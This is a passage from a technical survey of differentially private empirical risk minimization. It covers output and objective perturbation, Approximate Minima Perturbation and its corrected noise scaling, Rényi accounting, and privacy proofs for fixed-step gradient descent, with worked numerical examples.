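‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ s + (1 − ηλ)‖ŵ − w*‖, and hence ‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ s/(ηλ).

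With η = 1/0.26 and λ = 0.01, a trial step of length s ≤ 3.8×10⁻⁶ guarantees that ŵ is less than 10⁻⁴ from the exact minimizer. Without constraints, s equals η‖∇J(ŵ)‖, and the distance bound s/(ηλ) reduces to ‖∇J(ŵ)‖/λ. The noise may push the final model out of the constraint set, but projecting it back is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

### Zhang and colleagues: a fixed run of gradient descent

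Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Private ERM for Smooth Objectives*, add noise to the result of gradient descent without assuming that it has reached the minimum. Each record's loss, including its share of the penalty, has to be λ-strongly convex, β-smooth and L-Lipschitz in a ball around the origin. The algorithm takes T full gradient steps of size 1/(λ + β) from a fixed start and then adds noise for the sensitivity

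5L(λ + β)/(nλβ).

The bound comes from tracking how far apart two runs on neighbouring datasets can drift. It holds after any number of steps, so the procedure needs no tolerance or convergence test. However, the bound is at least 2.5 times the exact sensitivity. In the running example with L = 1, it is 0.052, compared with 0.0202 for a solver that meets γ = 10⁻⁶. The limit on the average extra loss for ten parameters rises from 0.023 to 0.154.

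For a suitable T, Zhang and colleagues bound the average excess loss by a constant times βL²d²/(n²ε²λ²) under pure differential privacy. With Gaussian noise, d log(1/δ) replaces d². The running time is of order nd log(nε/d) with λ and β held constant. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta's 2014 version of private stochastic gradient descent takes on the order of n² steps, each using one record.

The paper states its Gaussian result for every ε > 0, but Lowy and Razaviyayn point out that its noise formula does not guarantee privacy for arbitrarily large ε. The error does not affect the paper's experiments, because the noise still satisfies the exact condition of Balle and Wang at their largest setting, ε = 2 and δ = 0.001. However, a δ of 0.001 is a weak guarantee for datasets with up to 45,211 records.

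### Lowy and Razaviyayn: any solver

The algorithm of Lowy and Razaviyayn accepts any solver that achieves an objective gap of τ and scales the noise to Δ + 2√(2τ/λ), where Δ is the exact sensitivity. The loss has to be Lipschitz on a ball that contains the minimiser, and the objective has to be strongly convex. Smoothness is optional, but it improves the results considerably. For pure differential privacy the average excess loss is at most

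26 (β/λ)(L²/λ)(d/(εn))² for smooth losses, and 9 (L²/λ) · d/(εn) otherwise.

In the running example, with L = 1, ten parameters and ε = 0.5, the smooth bound is 0.27. The other bound is 1.8, which is higher than the loss of the all-zero model. *Output Perturbation for General Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, a shorter workshop paper by Lowy and Razaviyayn, bounds the excess loss on new data by the smooth term plus 5L²/(λn). The added term, 0.05 in this example, accounts for having only a finite sample.

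The main practical gain is speed. Zhang and colleagues' running time grows in proportion to β/λ. Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which adds momentum to each step, reduces the factor to √(β/λ). Its convergence theorem guarantees a gap of τ after about

√(β/λ) · ln((λ + β)R²/(2τ))

steps from a start within R of the minimum. For R = 100 and τ = 5×10⁻¹¹ that is about 160 steps in the running example instead of 353. At λ = 0.0001 the same 1% increase in noise takes about 1,800 steps instead of 34,500. For large datasets Lowy and Razaviyayn recommend Katyusha, an accelerated method that computes most of its steps from single records. Its total running time is of order d(n + √(nβ/λ)), apart from logarithmic factors.

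Lowy and Razaviyayn recommend a looser accuracy than a trainer would usually want, τ = L²/(λn²), which is 10⁻⁶ in the running example. This preserves the order of magnitude of the loss bound but multiplies the sensitivity by 1 + √2, from 0.020 to 0.048. About 50 more accelerated steps would reduce the increase to 1%. The extra accuracy takes this little computation only for smooth losses. For other losses, they use a stochastic subgradient method that needs 2L²/(λτ) steps, each on a single record. That is 200 million steps at τ = 10⁻⁶ and 4 trillion to limit the increase in sensitivity to 1%, so accepting more noise is the sensible choice there.

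The sensitivity bound and the Gaussian noise multiplier are also larger than necessary. For objectives with no curvature of their own, the algorithm adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and uses a sensitivity of 2(L + λR)/(nλ). A sensitivity of 2L/(nλ) is enough, because the penalty is the same for both datasets and cancels when they are compared. With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and R = 100, the extra λR term doubles the noise. The Gaussian formula is valid for every ε > 0, but at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ it gives a standard deviation of about 10.1 times the sensitivity, while the exact condition requires only 8.1 times.

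A more serious problem is that the algorithm requires a gap of τ only on average over the solver's randomness. This makes no difference for a deterministic solver. But suppose that a random solver always returns the exact minimiser when Alice's record is absent and, when it is present, returns a point at distance 1 from the minimiser with probability 10⁻⁸. In a one-parameter problem with curvature 0.01, that point has a gap of 0.005, so the average gap is 5×10⁻¹¹, as required. The noise for ε = 0.5 rarely reaches a distance of 1, so outputs near the distant point are over 500 times as likely with Alice's record as without it. Pure differential privacy allows a factor of at most 1.65.

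The stated privacy guarantee needs an error bound that holds in every run. For smooth losses, the trainer can ensure this by checking whether the full gradient is small enough when the randomized solver finishes, and continuing with deterministic steps if it isn't. If the guarantee allows δ > 0, the error can instead exceed its limit with probability at most p on every dataset, provided that (1 + e^ε)p is added to δ.

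### Experimental comparisons

Zhang and colleagues compared their output perturbation method with a version of the 2014 private stochastic gradient descent that used batches of 50 records, testing both on five public datasets with logistic and Huber regression. Output perturbation had lower excess loss in all 40 settings and was faster in 39. On a bank marketing dataset of 45,211 records, with a penalty of 0.1 and ε = 0.5, its excess loss was 0.011, compared with 0.409 for stochastic gradient descent, and it took about a thirteenth of the computing time.

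*Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019) reports the opposite ranking, with much better models from adding noise to the gradients than from either output or objective perturbation in its experiments. How the noise was calculated probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used the 2014 theorem to set the noise for stochastic gradient descent, and later privacy analyses showed that much less noise gives the same guarantee.

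## Adding a second noise after objective perturbation

Objective perturbation adds all of its noise before the solver runs, so none of it masks the solver's error. Iyengar and colleagues proposed Approximate Minima Perturbation (AMP) in 2019 to fix this. AMP runs the solver on the perturbed objective until the gradient is within a small tolerance of zero, then adds a second, much smaller noise to the point the solver returns. It works with any solver that can meet the tolerance. The second noise uses a small share of the privacy budget, and the tolerance must be stricter than for output perturbation.

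### The algorithm

The trainer starts with a loss that is L-Lipschitz and has second derivatives of at most c, a total budget (ε, δ), and a gradient tolerance γ chosen without looking at the data. In the notation used so far (the 2019 paper writes Λ for nλ), the steps are:

1. Split the budget into ε = ε₁ + ε₂ and δ = δ₁ + δ₂. The pair (ε₁, δ₁) pays for perturbing the objective, and (ε₂, δ₂) pays for the noise at the end. Also choose an ε₃ below ε₁, with ε₁ − ε₃ less than 1.
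2. Set the penalty so that nλ ≥ rc/(ε₁ − ε₃). For a generalised linear model r is 2. In general it is the number of parameters or twice the rank of one record's matrix of second derivatives, whichever is smaller.
3. Draw a normal vector b with standard deviation σ₁ = 2L(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ₁)))/ε₃ in each coordinate.
4. Run a solver on J(w) + b·w/n until the gradient of this perturbed objective has length at most γ. Call the result ŵ.
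5. Draw a normal vector η with standard deviation σ₂ = (γ/λ)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ₂)))/ε₂ in each coordinate.
6. Release ŵ + η.

Raising ε₃ towards ε₁ reduces the noise b but requires a stronger regularisation penalty. If γ were zero, σ₂ would also be zero and AMP would reduce to ordinary objective perturbation.

### The proof

Let w° be the exact minimiser of the perturbed objective. The program never computes it, but the released model equals

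w° + (ŵ − w° + η).

AMP is at least as private as a procedure that publishes w° and the noisy error ŵ − w° + η separately, because anyone could add those two values to get AMP's output.

Publishing w° is objective perturbation with an exact minimum, so the classical argument applies. The ratio of noise densities accounts for ε₃ of the privacy budget ε₁, and the ratio of determinants accounts for the remaining ε₁ − ε₃, so w° is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private.

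The noisy error has to be private for every possible value of w°, because the imaginary procedure has already published w°. For a fixed w° and a given dataset, the noise equation determines b, which determines the perturbed objective and the point the solver returns. (If the solver makes random choices, those are held fixed as well.) The error ŵ − w° is therefore a fixed vector for each of D and D′, and strong convexity limits its length to γ/λ in both cases. Adding η to the error is the Gaussian mechanism, with a guarantee of (ε₂, δ₂). Basic composition adds this guarantee to the one for publishing w° and gives (ε, δ).

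The argument depends only on the length of the solver's error. As in output perturbation, the rounding solver that revealed Alice's record is harmless here, and the solver may start from an earlier model that had no privacy protection. Redberg and colleagues point out that a trainer can try several learning rates without weakening the privacy guarantee, since every point that meets the tolerance has the same guarantee. But all the attempts must use the same b, because each new draw of b counts as another private run.

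One step in the 2019 proof is wrong, although its conclusion is true. Iyengar and colleagues bound the ratio of determinants by nλ/(nλ − rc) and conclude that the penalty in step 2 keeps the ratio below e^x, where x = ε₁ − ε₃. At the smallest allowed penalty, their bound equals 1/(1 − x), which is larger than e^x. The ratio itself is still below e^x because the bound is loose. Comparing both determinants with the one for the shared records, as Watkins and Arora do, gives a ratio of at most 1 + c/(nλ) for a generalised linear model, which is at most e^(x/2).

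### A missing factor of two

The formula for σ₂ contains a mistake that affects the guarantee. It uses γ/λ, the largest possible length of the error, as the sensitivity, but the errors under D and D′ can differ by as much as 2γ/λ, as in output perturbation. Redberg and colleagues use 2γ/λ in their own proof for AMP.

Doubling σ₂ restores the stated privacy guarantee. If a program keeps the published value, the paper's noise formula guarantees only 2ε₂ for the last step, so the total rises from ε to ε + ε₂. At the paper's recommended split, with 1% of the budget for the second noise, a stated ε of 1 becomes 1.01. If half the budget goes to the second noise, an option in the paper's tuning grid, the provable total is 1.5.

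### A worked example

Take logistic regression with n = 10,000, L = 1 and c = 1/4, and a budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Giving 1% to the second noise sets ε₂ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 10⁻¹⁰. The paper's rule for ε₃ gives 0.897, which leaves 0.093 for the determinants. The penalty is then nλ = 0.5/0.093, or about 5.4, so λ is about 0.00054. The first noise, b, has a standard deviation of 15.8 in each coordinate. The second depends on the tolerance:

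| Tolerance γ | Largest solver error, γ/λ | σ₂ as published | σ₂ doubled | σ₂ from the exact Gaussian condition, sensitivity 2γ/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ (1/n²) | 0.000019 | 0.0145 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0019 | 1.45 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.19 | 145 | 290 | 186 |

The tolerance in the last row is about the size of scikit-learn's default, and the resulting noise would overwhelm any model. Even 10⁻⁶ is far too loose, though it adds only 1% to the noise in output perturbation on a dataset of this size. The second noise gets such a tiny share of the privacy budget (ε₂ = 0.01) that the published formula multiplies the sensitivity by about 780.

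Whether 0.029 is small depends on the direction. The first noise shifts the minimiser by about 2.9 in directions where only the penalty curves the objective, but by only 0.016 where the curvature is 0.1. At γ = 10⁻⁸, the second noise is thus larger than the effect of the first in the directions that the data determine best. (Output perturbation with the same penalty would add noise of about 1.9 in every direction.) Reducing γ to 10⁻⁹ would cut the second noise to 0.003 and take roughly another hundred steps of accelerated gradient descent. Tightening γ is usually better than giving the second noise more of the privacy budget.

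As with output perturbation, and for the same reasons, the solver must reach the tolerance on every dataset. Redberg and colleagues prefer a gradient test to a fixed number of steps because the minimiser of an unconstrained problem could be anywhere. For logistic regression, however, the program can calculate a sufficient number of steps in advance. At w = 0, the gradient of the perturbed objective has length at most 1/2 + ‖b‖/n, so the minimiser lies within (1/2 + ‖b‖/n)/λ of zero. Because b does not depend on the data, the program may use it to set the number of steps. With 20 parameters, the distance is typically at most 943, and about 8,300 gradient steps from zero bring the error below γ/λ for γ = 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent with this fixed number of steps can serve as the backup when a faster solver fails.

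### The 2019 experiments

Iyengar and colleagues tested AMP on 13 datasets. Nine were public, with between 5,000 and 581,012 records and up to 47,236 features. The other four came from the ride-hailing company Uber and had 4 to 19 million records with 20 to 294 features. The rivals were:

- DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients during training
- two versions of private permutation-based SGD, a form of output perturbation that derives its sensitivity from the behaviour of stochastic gradient descent
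- private Frank–Wolfe, a method for constrained problems whose error hardly grows with the number of features.

The AMP experiments used SciPy's BFGS solver for datasets with few features. They used L-BFGS-B for sparse datasets with many features, because the full matrix of curvature estimates that BFGS stores did not fit in memory. The tolerance γ was 1/n² in every run, where n is the number of training records. This choice follows from the paper's accuracy theorem. The excess loss depends on the square root of γ, so γ must be of order 1/n² to keep the solver's contribution at order 1/n, the same as for exact objective perturbation. The paper reports that the solvers met this tolerance on every dataset. For the largest Uber dataset, 1/n² is about 4×10⁻¹⁵, and rounding error in the computed gradient could be of similar size.

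The experiments used ε between 0.01 and 10 and δ = 1/n², and the paper reports the average accuracy of ten models for each setting. AMP was generally the most accurate. Frank–Wolfe did better on some datasets with many features, where a model that uses only a few of them predicts well. On all four Uber datasets, the best private model was within 4 percentage points of ordinary logistic regression even at very strict privacy settings. At more usual settings, it was within 2 points on two of the datasets, equally accurate on another and slightly more accurate on the last.

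These comparisons leave out the cost of tuning. For every algorithm the authors searched a grid of settings and reported the one with the best average accuracy on the test data, which no real deployment could do for free. Their version of AMP without tuning is therefore the more useful result. It fixes L = 1, ε₂ = 0.01ε and δ₂ = 0.01δ, and for datasets with few features it sets

ε₃ = ε₁ · max{min{0.887 + 0.019/ε₁^0.373, 0.99}, 1 − 0.99/ε₁}.

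For datasets with many features, 0.97 replaces the inner minimum. The authors fitted these rules to two synthetic datasets, so the other eleven were a fair test of everything but L, which they had chosen after looking at all of them. For most values of ε, the untuned version was nearly as accurate as the tuned one.

### Setting the second noise by the objective gap

Later in 2019, *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* gave a version for problems with a bounded constraint set. The solver returns a point whose objective gap is at most τ, and the program adds Gaussian noise, then projects the result back onto the set. Each of the two noises gets half the privacy budget. The paper derives a sensitivity of √(8τ/λ), which already includes the factor of two.

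The purpose was to show that objective perturbation can reach the best possible loss on new data, up to constants, with little computation. The method needs on the order of n log n single-record gradient evaluations when the solver is SVRG, which corrects single-record gradients with an occasional gradient over all records. The result applies when each record's loss curves in only one direction, as in a generalised linear model.

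The printed constants need checking before use. The proof cites the paper's own theorem for exact objective perturbation to give the exact minimiser a guarantee of (ε/2, δ/2). With those values, the theorem gives a variance of 40L² ln(2/δ)/ε² for the first noise and requires c ≤ εnλ/2. The algorithm uses 20L² ln(1/δ)/ε² and allows c up to εnλ, so the stated guarantee does not follow. The variance of the second noise, 40τ ln(1/δ)/(λε²), is sufficient, but only because the paper writes its penalty as λ‖w‖², which has a curvature of 2λ. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the variance would have to be twice as large for the same λ.

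As with Lowy and Razaviyayn's output perturbation, the convergence theorem for SVRG bounds the gap only on average. This bound shrinks by a tenth each round, so by Markov's inequality, about 200 extra rounds would bring the probability that the gap exceeds τ below 10⁻⁹. The trainer could multiply this probability by the usual factor of 1 + e^ε and add the result to δ.

Redberg and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the gradient. Their solver, the stochastic average gradient method, also works on single records, but their program computes the full gradient norm after every n steps and stops only when the norm is small enough. Bad luck can therefore make the run longer, but it does not weaken the guarantee on the model. For smooth generalised linear models, the run takes on the order of n log n gradient evaluations or fewer with high probability, while DP-SGD needs on the order of n² to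 reach the best possible training loss.

### Losses that are not generalised linear models

The proof by Iyengar and colleagues does not establish their claim that AMP is valid for any convex loss that is smooth and Lipschitz. It treats the ratio of noise densities as an ordinary Gaussian mechanism, in which the vector that the noise must hide is fixed before the noise is drawn. In objective perturbation, that vector is the difference between two gradients at the released model, ∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ′(w), and the released model depends on the noise b.

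For a generalised linear model, the dependence weakens the bound only slightly, because each record's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector x and only b·x enters the bound. For other losses, the gradient can point towards b, so the proof must account for the full length of b, which grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

In the worked example, σ₁ = 15.8 and the budget for the noise ratio is ε₃ = 0.897. With a generalised linear model, the logarithm of the ratio exceeds that budget with probability below 10⁻¹¹, well within δ₁, so AMP's first noise is large enough despite the faulty argument. For losses without this structure, the larger penalty in step 2 handles the determinants, but σ₁ does not increase with the number of parameters. With 100 parameters, the bound on the logarithm is already about 1.27 for a b of typical length. A bound above the budget does not prove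 that privacy fails, but it means AMP has no privacy proof outside generalised linear models.

The oversight dates back to the 2012 proof by Kifer and colleagues. Redberg and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Agarwal, Kale, Singh and Thakurta with finding it independently. Thakurta was also an author of the 2012 paper and of AMP. The oversight does not affect the 2019 experiments because they used logistic regression and a smoothed support vector machine, with a separate yes-or-no model for each class when there were more than two.

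### Accounting for both noises together

AMP gives each noise its own ε and δ and adds them up. This wastes privacy budget because the second noise must meet its own very small δ₂ with a very small ε₂. Redberg and colleagues instead use Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an average of the probability ratio raised to a power set by the order α. The bounds for successive noises at the same α add, and the trainer converts the sum to an (ε, δ) guarantee only once.

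For a generalised linear model and the addition or removal of one record, their theorem bounds the cost at order α > 1 by

R(α) = αL²/(2σ₁²) + α(2γ/λ)²/(2σ₂²) − ln(1 − c/(nλ)) + ln(2Φ(s))/(α − 1),

after evaluating an expectation that they leave in the formula. Here s = (α − 1)L/σ₁, and nλ must be larger than c. The total ε is the smallest value of R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) over all α. The term with σ₁ is the cost of a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity L, the term with σ₂ covers the solver's error, and the other two are the surcharge for perturbing the objective instead of the output.

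With the settings of the worked example, including the published σ₂ of 0.0145 at γ = 10⁻⁸, the smallest ε is about 0.44 at δ = 10⁻⁸. Converting this to a guarantee for replacing a record gives an ε of about 0.90 at the same δ. The model in this example therefore satisfies the advertised ε = 1, because the slack elsewhere in AMP's formulas more than makes up for the missing factor of two.

The larger benefit is a looser tolerance. The privacy loss from the second noise is proportional to the square of (2γ/λ)/σ₂, so it is small once σ₂ is a few dozen times 2γ/λ, the largest difference between two solver errors. In their experiments, Redberg and colleagues set σ₂ to 0.15 and let the solver stop once the gradient of the summed loss had length at most 0.01, which means γ = 10⁻⁶ for 10,000 records. In the worked example, these values raise ε for replacement from 0.90 to 0.96, still below 1. AMP's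 own formula, with the factor of two, would require a second noise of 2.9 at that tolerance, almost twenty times as much.

### Clipped gradients and a comparison with DP-SGD

Every version so far needs a loss with bounded gradients, which rules out squared loss on an unbounded set of models. Redberg and colleagues remove this condition by clipping gradients, as DP-SGD does, so that any record's gradient longer than a threshold C is shortened to length C. For a generalised linear model, this is equivalent to replacing the loss with a straight line wherever its gradient would be longer than C. The new loss is still convex and no less smooth, so the solver has a proper objective to minimise, and C replaces L in the formula for R(α). The clipped loss has no second derivative where the curve meets the line. The paper cites an earlier argument for a similar loss and leaves this part of the proof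 to the reader.

The experiments compared this version of AMP with DP-SGD on four of the 2019 datasets, with δ = 10⁻⁵. DP-SGD's accuracy depends heavily on the learning rate, and each rate that a trainer tries on the private data costs privacy. One set of DP-SGD runs ignored that cost and another paid for it. AMP could try ten learning rates for its solver free of charge. Test accuracy on two of the datasets was:

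| Dataset | ε | AMP | DP-SGD, tuning paid for | DP-SGD, tuning ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 90.05% | 77.34% | 93.85% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 94.50% | 93.15% | 95.25% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.30% | 95.17% | 95.43% |
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.37% | 78.32% | 81.61% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.18% | 82.40% | 83.54% |
| Adult | 8 | 83.99% | 83.66% | 84.19% |

AMP beat DP-SGD in all six rows when DP-SGD's tuning counted toward its privacy budget, and lost in all six when it didn't. The differences are large only at ε = 0.1. How tuning was counted may explain some of the disagreement among earlier comparisons about which method is better. A trainer who already knows a good learning rate, perhaps from public data of the same kind, doesn't need to tune on the private data and would do slightly better with DP-SGD here.

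The paper also mentions a bias against DP-SGD. Both methods used Rényi accounting, because the best available results on private tuning were in that form, but numerical methods that track the whole privacy curve give DP-SGD a smaller ε for the same noise. The experiments tuned only the learning rate, and tuning the batch size or the number of epochs as well would have increased DP-SGD's privacy loss.

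### Other kinds of noise

In high dimensions, Gaussian noise that is modest in each coordinate adds up to a long vector. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* proposes noise with a uniformly random direction and a length drawn from a scaled half-normal distribution. For the same privacy guarantee, this noise is shorter on average than standard Gaussian noise, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the paper recommends it in 14 or more dimensions. The paper applies it to output, objective and gradient perturbation and reports better accuracy for regression and support vector machines. Changing the noise in the objective does not by itself account for the solver's error, so objective perturbation with this noise still needs protection after the solver has finished.

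Cortild and Cartis change the perturbation itself. To the summed loss they add

a·(w − w₀) + (σ²/2)(w − w₀)ᵀW(w − w₀),

where w₀ is a fixed public point, a is a normal vector and W is a random positive definite matrix. The random curvature provides both privacy and strong convexity. The loss no longer needs bounded gradients everywhere. It is enough that it is smooth and convex and that the gradients of any two possible records differ by a bounded amount at w₀. Squared loss meets this condition when features and labels are bounded, and the method also allows hard constraints and penalties without a derivative, which AMP does not.

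The treatment of the solver follows AMP. If the random term supplies a curvature of at least κ, except with a small probability that the trainer adds to δ, and the solver's objective gap is at most τ, the program adds a final Gaussian noise with standard deviation

(2/ε₂) · √(2τ/κ) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ₂)).

The original AMP is missing the leading factor of 2. For a smooth problem without constraints, the stopping test requires a gradient of length at most √(2τκ).

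The paper's experiments do not test this correction. They fit a least-squares model with a lasso penalty, run the solver for 1,000 iterations and omit the final noise. The stated reason for the omission is to isolate the effect of the random curvature, but it means the fitted models lack the complete method's guarantee. In the reported results, the training loss under ordinary objective perturbation grows as the constraint set widens, while the loss under quadratic perturbation stays almost constant.

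The stability probably arises because the fitted model hardly differs from one with every parameter at zero, whose loss does not depend on the constraint set. In one of the settings, with 300 records, 70 features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the privacy theorem requires a κ of at least a million. The data could contribute a curvature of at most 525,000 in any direction, and would normally contribute far less. With w₀ = 0, a perturbation that strong limits the fitted parameter vector to a length of about 0.02 for a typical draw of the noise. The required curvature stays the same as records are added, while the curvature from the data grows, so the method should be more useful on datasets much larger than those in the experiments, which had at most 400 records.

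## Proving privacy for a fixed number of gradient steps

AMP works with any solver because its second noise hides the solver's error. Watkins and Arora proved that plain gradient descent can do without that noise if it takes a fixed and sufficiently large number of steps. Their procedure is short:

1. Draw a normal vector z with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.
2. Start at w₀ = 0 and take N steps wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(∇J(wₖ) + z), using the same z every time.
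3. Release w_N.

The vector z is written b/n in ordinary objective perturbation. The trainer chooses σ, N and a step size η of at most 1/β before looking at the data. The program never tests for convergence and adds nothing to w_N.

### From the noise to the last iterate

The classical proof uses the zero gradient at the minimiser to recover the noise from the released model. After N steps the gradient is not zero, so Watkins and Arora instead study the map from the noise vector z to the released model w_N. For a given dataset, each step is a smooth function of z and the previous point, so w_N is a smooth function of z. If no two noise vectors lead to the same w_N, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the released model, as it does for the exact minimiser.

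Whether the map is one-to-one depends on its Jacobian. Write Pₖ for the matrix of partial derivatives of wₖ with respect to z. Differentiating the update gives

Pₖ₊₁ = AₖPₖ − ηI, with P₀ = 0 and Aₖ = I − η∇²J(wₖ).

Each step multiplies the accumulated effect of the noise z by Aₖ, which shrinks it, and adds −ηI because the gradient includes z. P₀ is zero because the starting point does not depend on z. If the starting point were a positive multiple of z, P₀ would be positive and could cancel the negative contribution from the steps, as in the earlier counterexample.

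### A quadratic that can be solved by hand

Take one parameter and the objective J(w) = hw²/2 + sw, with curvature h. The update is wₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)wₖ − η(s + z), and from a start at zero it gives

w_N = −m_N(s + z), where m_N = (1 − (1 − ηh)ᴺ)/h.

The derivative with respect to z is −m_N, which is never zero, so the map is one-to-one for every N ≥ 1. If the replaced record changes only s, then for any N the result is exactly as private as the minimiser, as in the earlier run from zero.

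Changing the curvature as well makes N matter. Suppose the replacement record raises h from 1 to 1.1, and η = 1/2:

| Steps N | m_N for h = 1 | m_N for h = 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 1.034 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.892 | 1.086 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 1.099 |
| Exact minimiser | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.100 |

The last column is the determinant ratio in the privacy proof. In this example, the ratio approaches the exact minimiser's value from below, so it contributes less to the privacy loss in a short run than in a complete one.

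### Why changing curvature is harder

In logistic regression the curvature changes from point to point, and with several parameters each Aₖ is a matrix. Unrolling the recursion gives

P_N = −η(I + A_N₋₁ + A_N₋₁A_N₋₂ + … + A_N₋₁A_N₋₂⋯A₁).

Every Aₖ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ρ = 1 − ηλ. A single such matrix never turns a vector by more than a right angle, but several in succession can. For example, projecting an east-pointing vector onto the north-east line, then the north line, then the north-west line gives a vector that points partly west, even though each projection is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues 0 and 1. Some products in the sum can therefore partly cancel the identity matrix at the front, and the formula alone does not rule out a total of zero in some direction. A small change in the noise in that direction would leave the model unchanged to first order, and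 the density formula would divide by zero.

A direct estimate of the lengths is too weak to rule this out. The estimate works only if ρ²/(1 − ρ) is below 1, which requires the condition number β/λ to be less than about 2.6. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.26, the condition number is 26 and ρ²/(1 − ρ) is about 24.

### Freezing the curvature

Watkins and Arora compare the real recursion with one in which the curvature stays fixed at its value at the released point, H = ∇²J(w_N). The frozen recursion has the solution

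P̃_N = −H⁻¹(I − (I − ηH)ᴺ).

This is the one-dimensional formula applied separately along each eigenvector of H. With η = 1/β, every eigenvalue of P̃_N is at most −1/β, so the frozen map is invertible.

The difference between the two Jacobians shrinks as N grows, for reasons that depend on when a step happens. An early step takes place far from w_N, where the curvature may be quite different, but all the later steps shrink its effect. A late step has little time to be shrunk, but by then the curvature is almost the same as at w_N. Either way, a step contributes an error of order ρᴺ⁻¹ at most, and the total is at most

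(ηMR/λ) · Nρᴺ⁻¹.

Here M limits how fast the second derivatives of J can change, and R is an upper bound on ‖∇J(0) + z‖/λ. For the logistic loss with features of norm at most 1, M is 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. Once the total is below 1/β, P_N is negative in every direction, as P̃_N is. Moving the noise in any direction then moves the model partly in the opposite direction, so two different noise vectors cannot produce the same model. In the paper's numerical example, the total falls below 1/β after about 320 steps.

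R grows with the length of the noise vector z, so no single N works for every z. The proof therefore covers only noise vectors inside a large ball and includes the probability of drawing a vector outside it in δ.

### The two ratios

Let z and z′ be the noise vectors that lead to the same model w under neighbouring datasets D and D′, with Jacobians P_N and P′_N. Then

ln(p(w | D)/p(w | D′)) = ln(ν(z)/ν(z′)) + ln(|det P′_N|/|det P_N|),

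where ν is the density of the noise.

This requires z′ to exist. To show that it does, Watkins and Arora start from the model that D′ gives with the noise z. That model is within 2L/(nλ) of w, because two runs with the same noise are never further apart than that. They then move the target in a straight line from this model towards w and track the noise vector that produces it. Because P_N is bounded away from zero, the noise vector moves only a limited distance, and they allow for this by giving D′ a slightly larger ball.

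The density ratio uses the noise equation from the classical proof with an extra term r: z = −∇J(w_N) + r, where r is the gradient of the perturbed objective after the last step. In gradient descent, the length of r is at most ρᴺ‖∇J(0) + z‖, which quickly becomes negligible as N grows. That leaves the difference between two records' gradients. In a generalised linear model, this difference lies in the plane of the records' two feature vectors, so only two projections of the noise matter, regardless of the number of parameters.

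Bounding the ratio of determinants requires control over the derivatives of r, which the frozen comparison provides and a gradient tolerance does not. Both frozen Jacobians use the curvature at the same point w, so the bound of 1 + c/(nλ) on the ratio of their determinants still holds. The gap between the real and frozen Jacobians adds a correction that shrinks as N grows.

### The theorem

Write G = 2L/n for the largest change one record can make to the gradient. Choose a number u ≥ 0 and set

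- r_u = σ(√d* + u), the radius of the ball of noise vectors, where d* is the smaller of d and n + 1
- r′ = r_u + 2βG/λ, the radius of the larger ball for the neighbouring dataset
- R = (r′ + L)/λ.

The number of steps has to satisfy

N ≥ (2/(ηλ)) · ln max{2λRr′/(Gσ), 8βMR/(eρλ² · min{1, MG/β}), 4}.

The first entry keeps the leftover gradient small compared with the noise. The second keeps the real Jacobian close to the frozen one, and the 4 ensures that Nρᴺᐟ² is already decreasing. The number of parameters affects the bound only through the √d* inside the logarithm.

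For such an N, the released model is (ε, δ(ε))-differentially private for every ε ≥ ε₀. The floor ε₀ is the sum of four terms:

| Term in ε₀ | What it pays for | As N grows |
|---|---|---|
| (G²/(2σ²))(1 + ρᴺᐟ²)² | The replaced record's effect on the density ratio | Falls to G²/(2σ²) |
| (G/σ)ρᴺᐟ² | The leftover gradient | Vanishes |
| ln(1 + c/(nλ)) | The replaced record's effect on the determinants | Stays constant |
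| min{1, MG/β}(eηλ/2)Nρᴺᐟ² | Curvature that changes during the run | Vanishes |

The matching δ is

δ(ε) = e^(−u²/2) + (2G/σ) · Q((σ/G)(ε − ε₀)),

where Q(t) = φ(t) − t(1 − Φ(t)) and φ is the standard normal density. The first part, the truncation share, covers noise vectors outside the ball. The second covers outputs inside it whose probability ratio exceeds e^ε.

The program never uses u, so the analyst can choose it to suit the calculation. If u grows slowly with N, the truncation share also goes to zero, and the whole bound converges to the one that the same argument gives for the exact minimiser. The terms that depend on N decay geometrically, except that the last one also has a factor of N.

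The bound is reasonably tight. For a linear loss with the usual penalty, the true privacy is known because w_N is a rescaled Gaussian mechanism. The determinant terms are zero for this loss, and the second part of the formula gives δ = 3.64×10⁻⁸ at σ = 5G and ε = 1, compared with a true δ of 1.75×10⁻⁸.

Watkins and Arora also give a recipe for a target ε of at most 1. It sets u = √(2 ln(2/δ)) and σ = 4Gu/ε, requires λ ≥ c/(n(e^(ε/4) − 1)), and takes N large enough to meet the threshold and keep the total of the decaying terms at or below ε/4. The recipe is convenient but adds more noise than necessary. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, it gives a σ of about 23G, while the example below meets the same target with σ = 5G. A trainer is better off trying candidate values of σ in the formula for δ(ε).

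### A calculated example

Watkins and Arora illustrate the theorem with logistic regression on n = 10⁶ records, each with d = 10⁴ features and normalised to length at most 1, using λ = 0.01. They calculated this example from the constants and did not train a model on such data.

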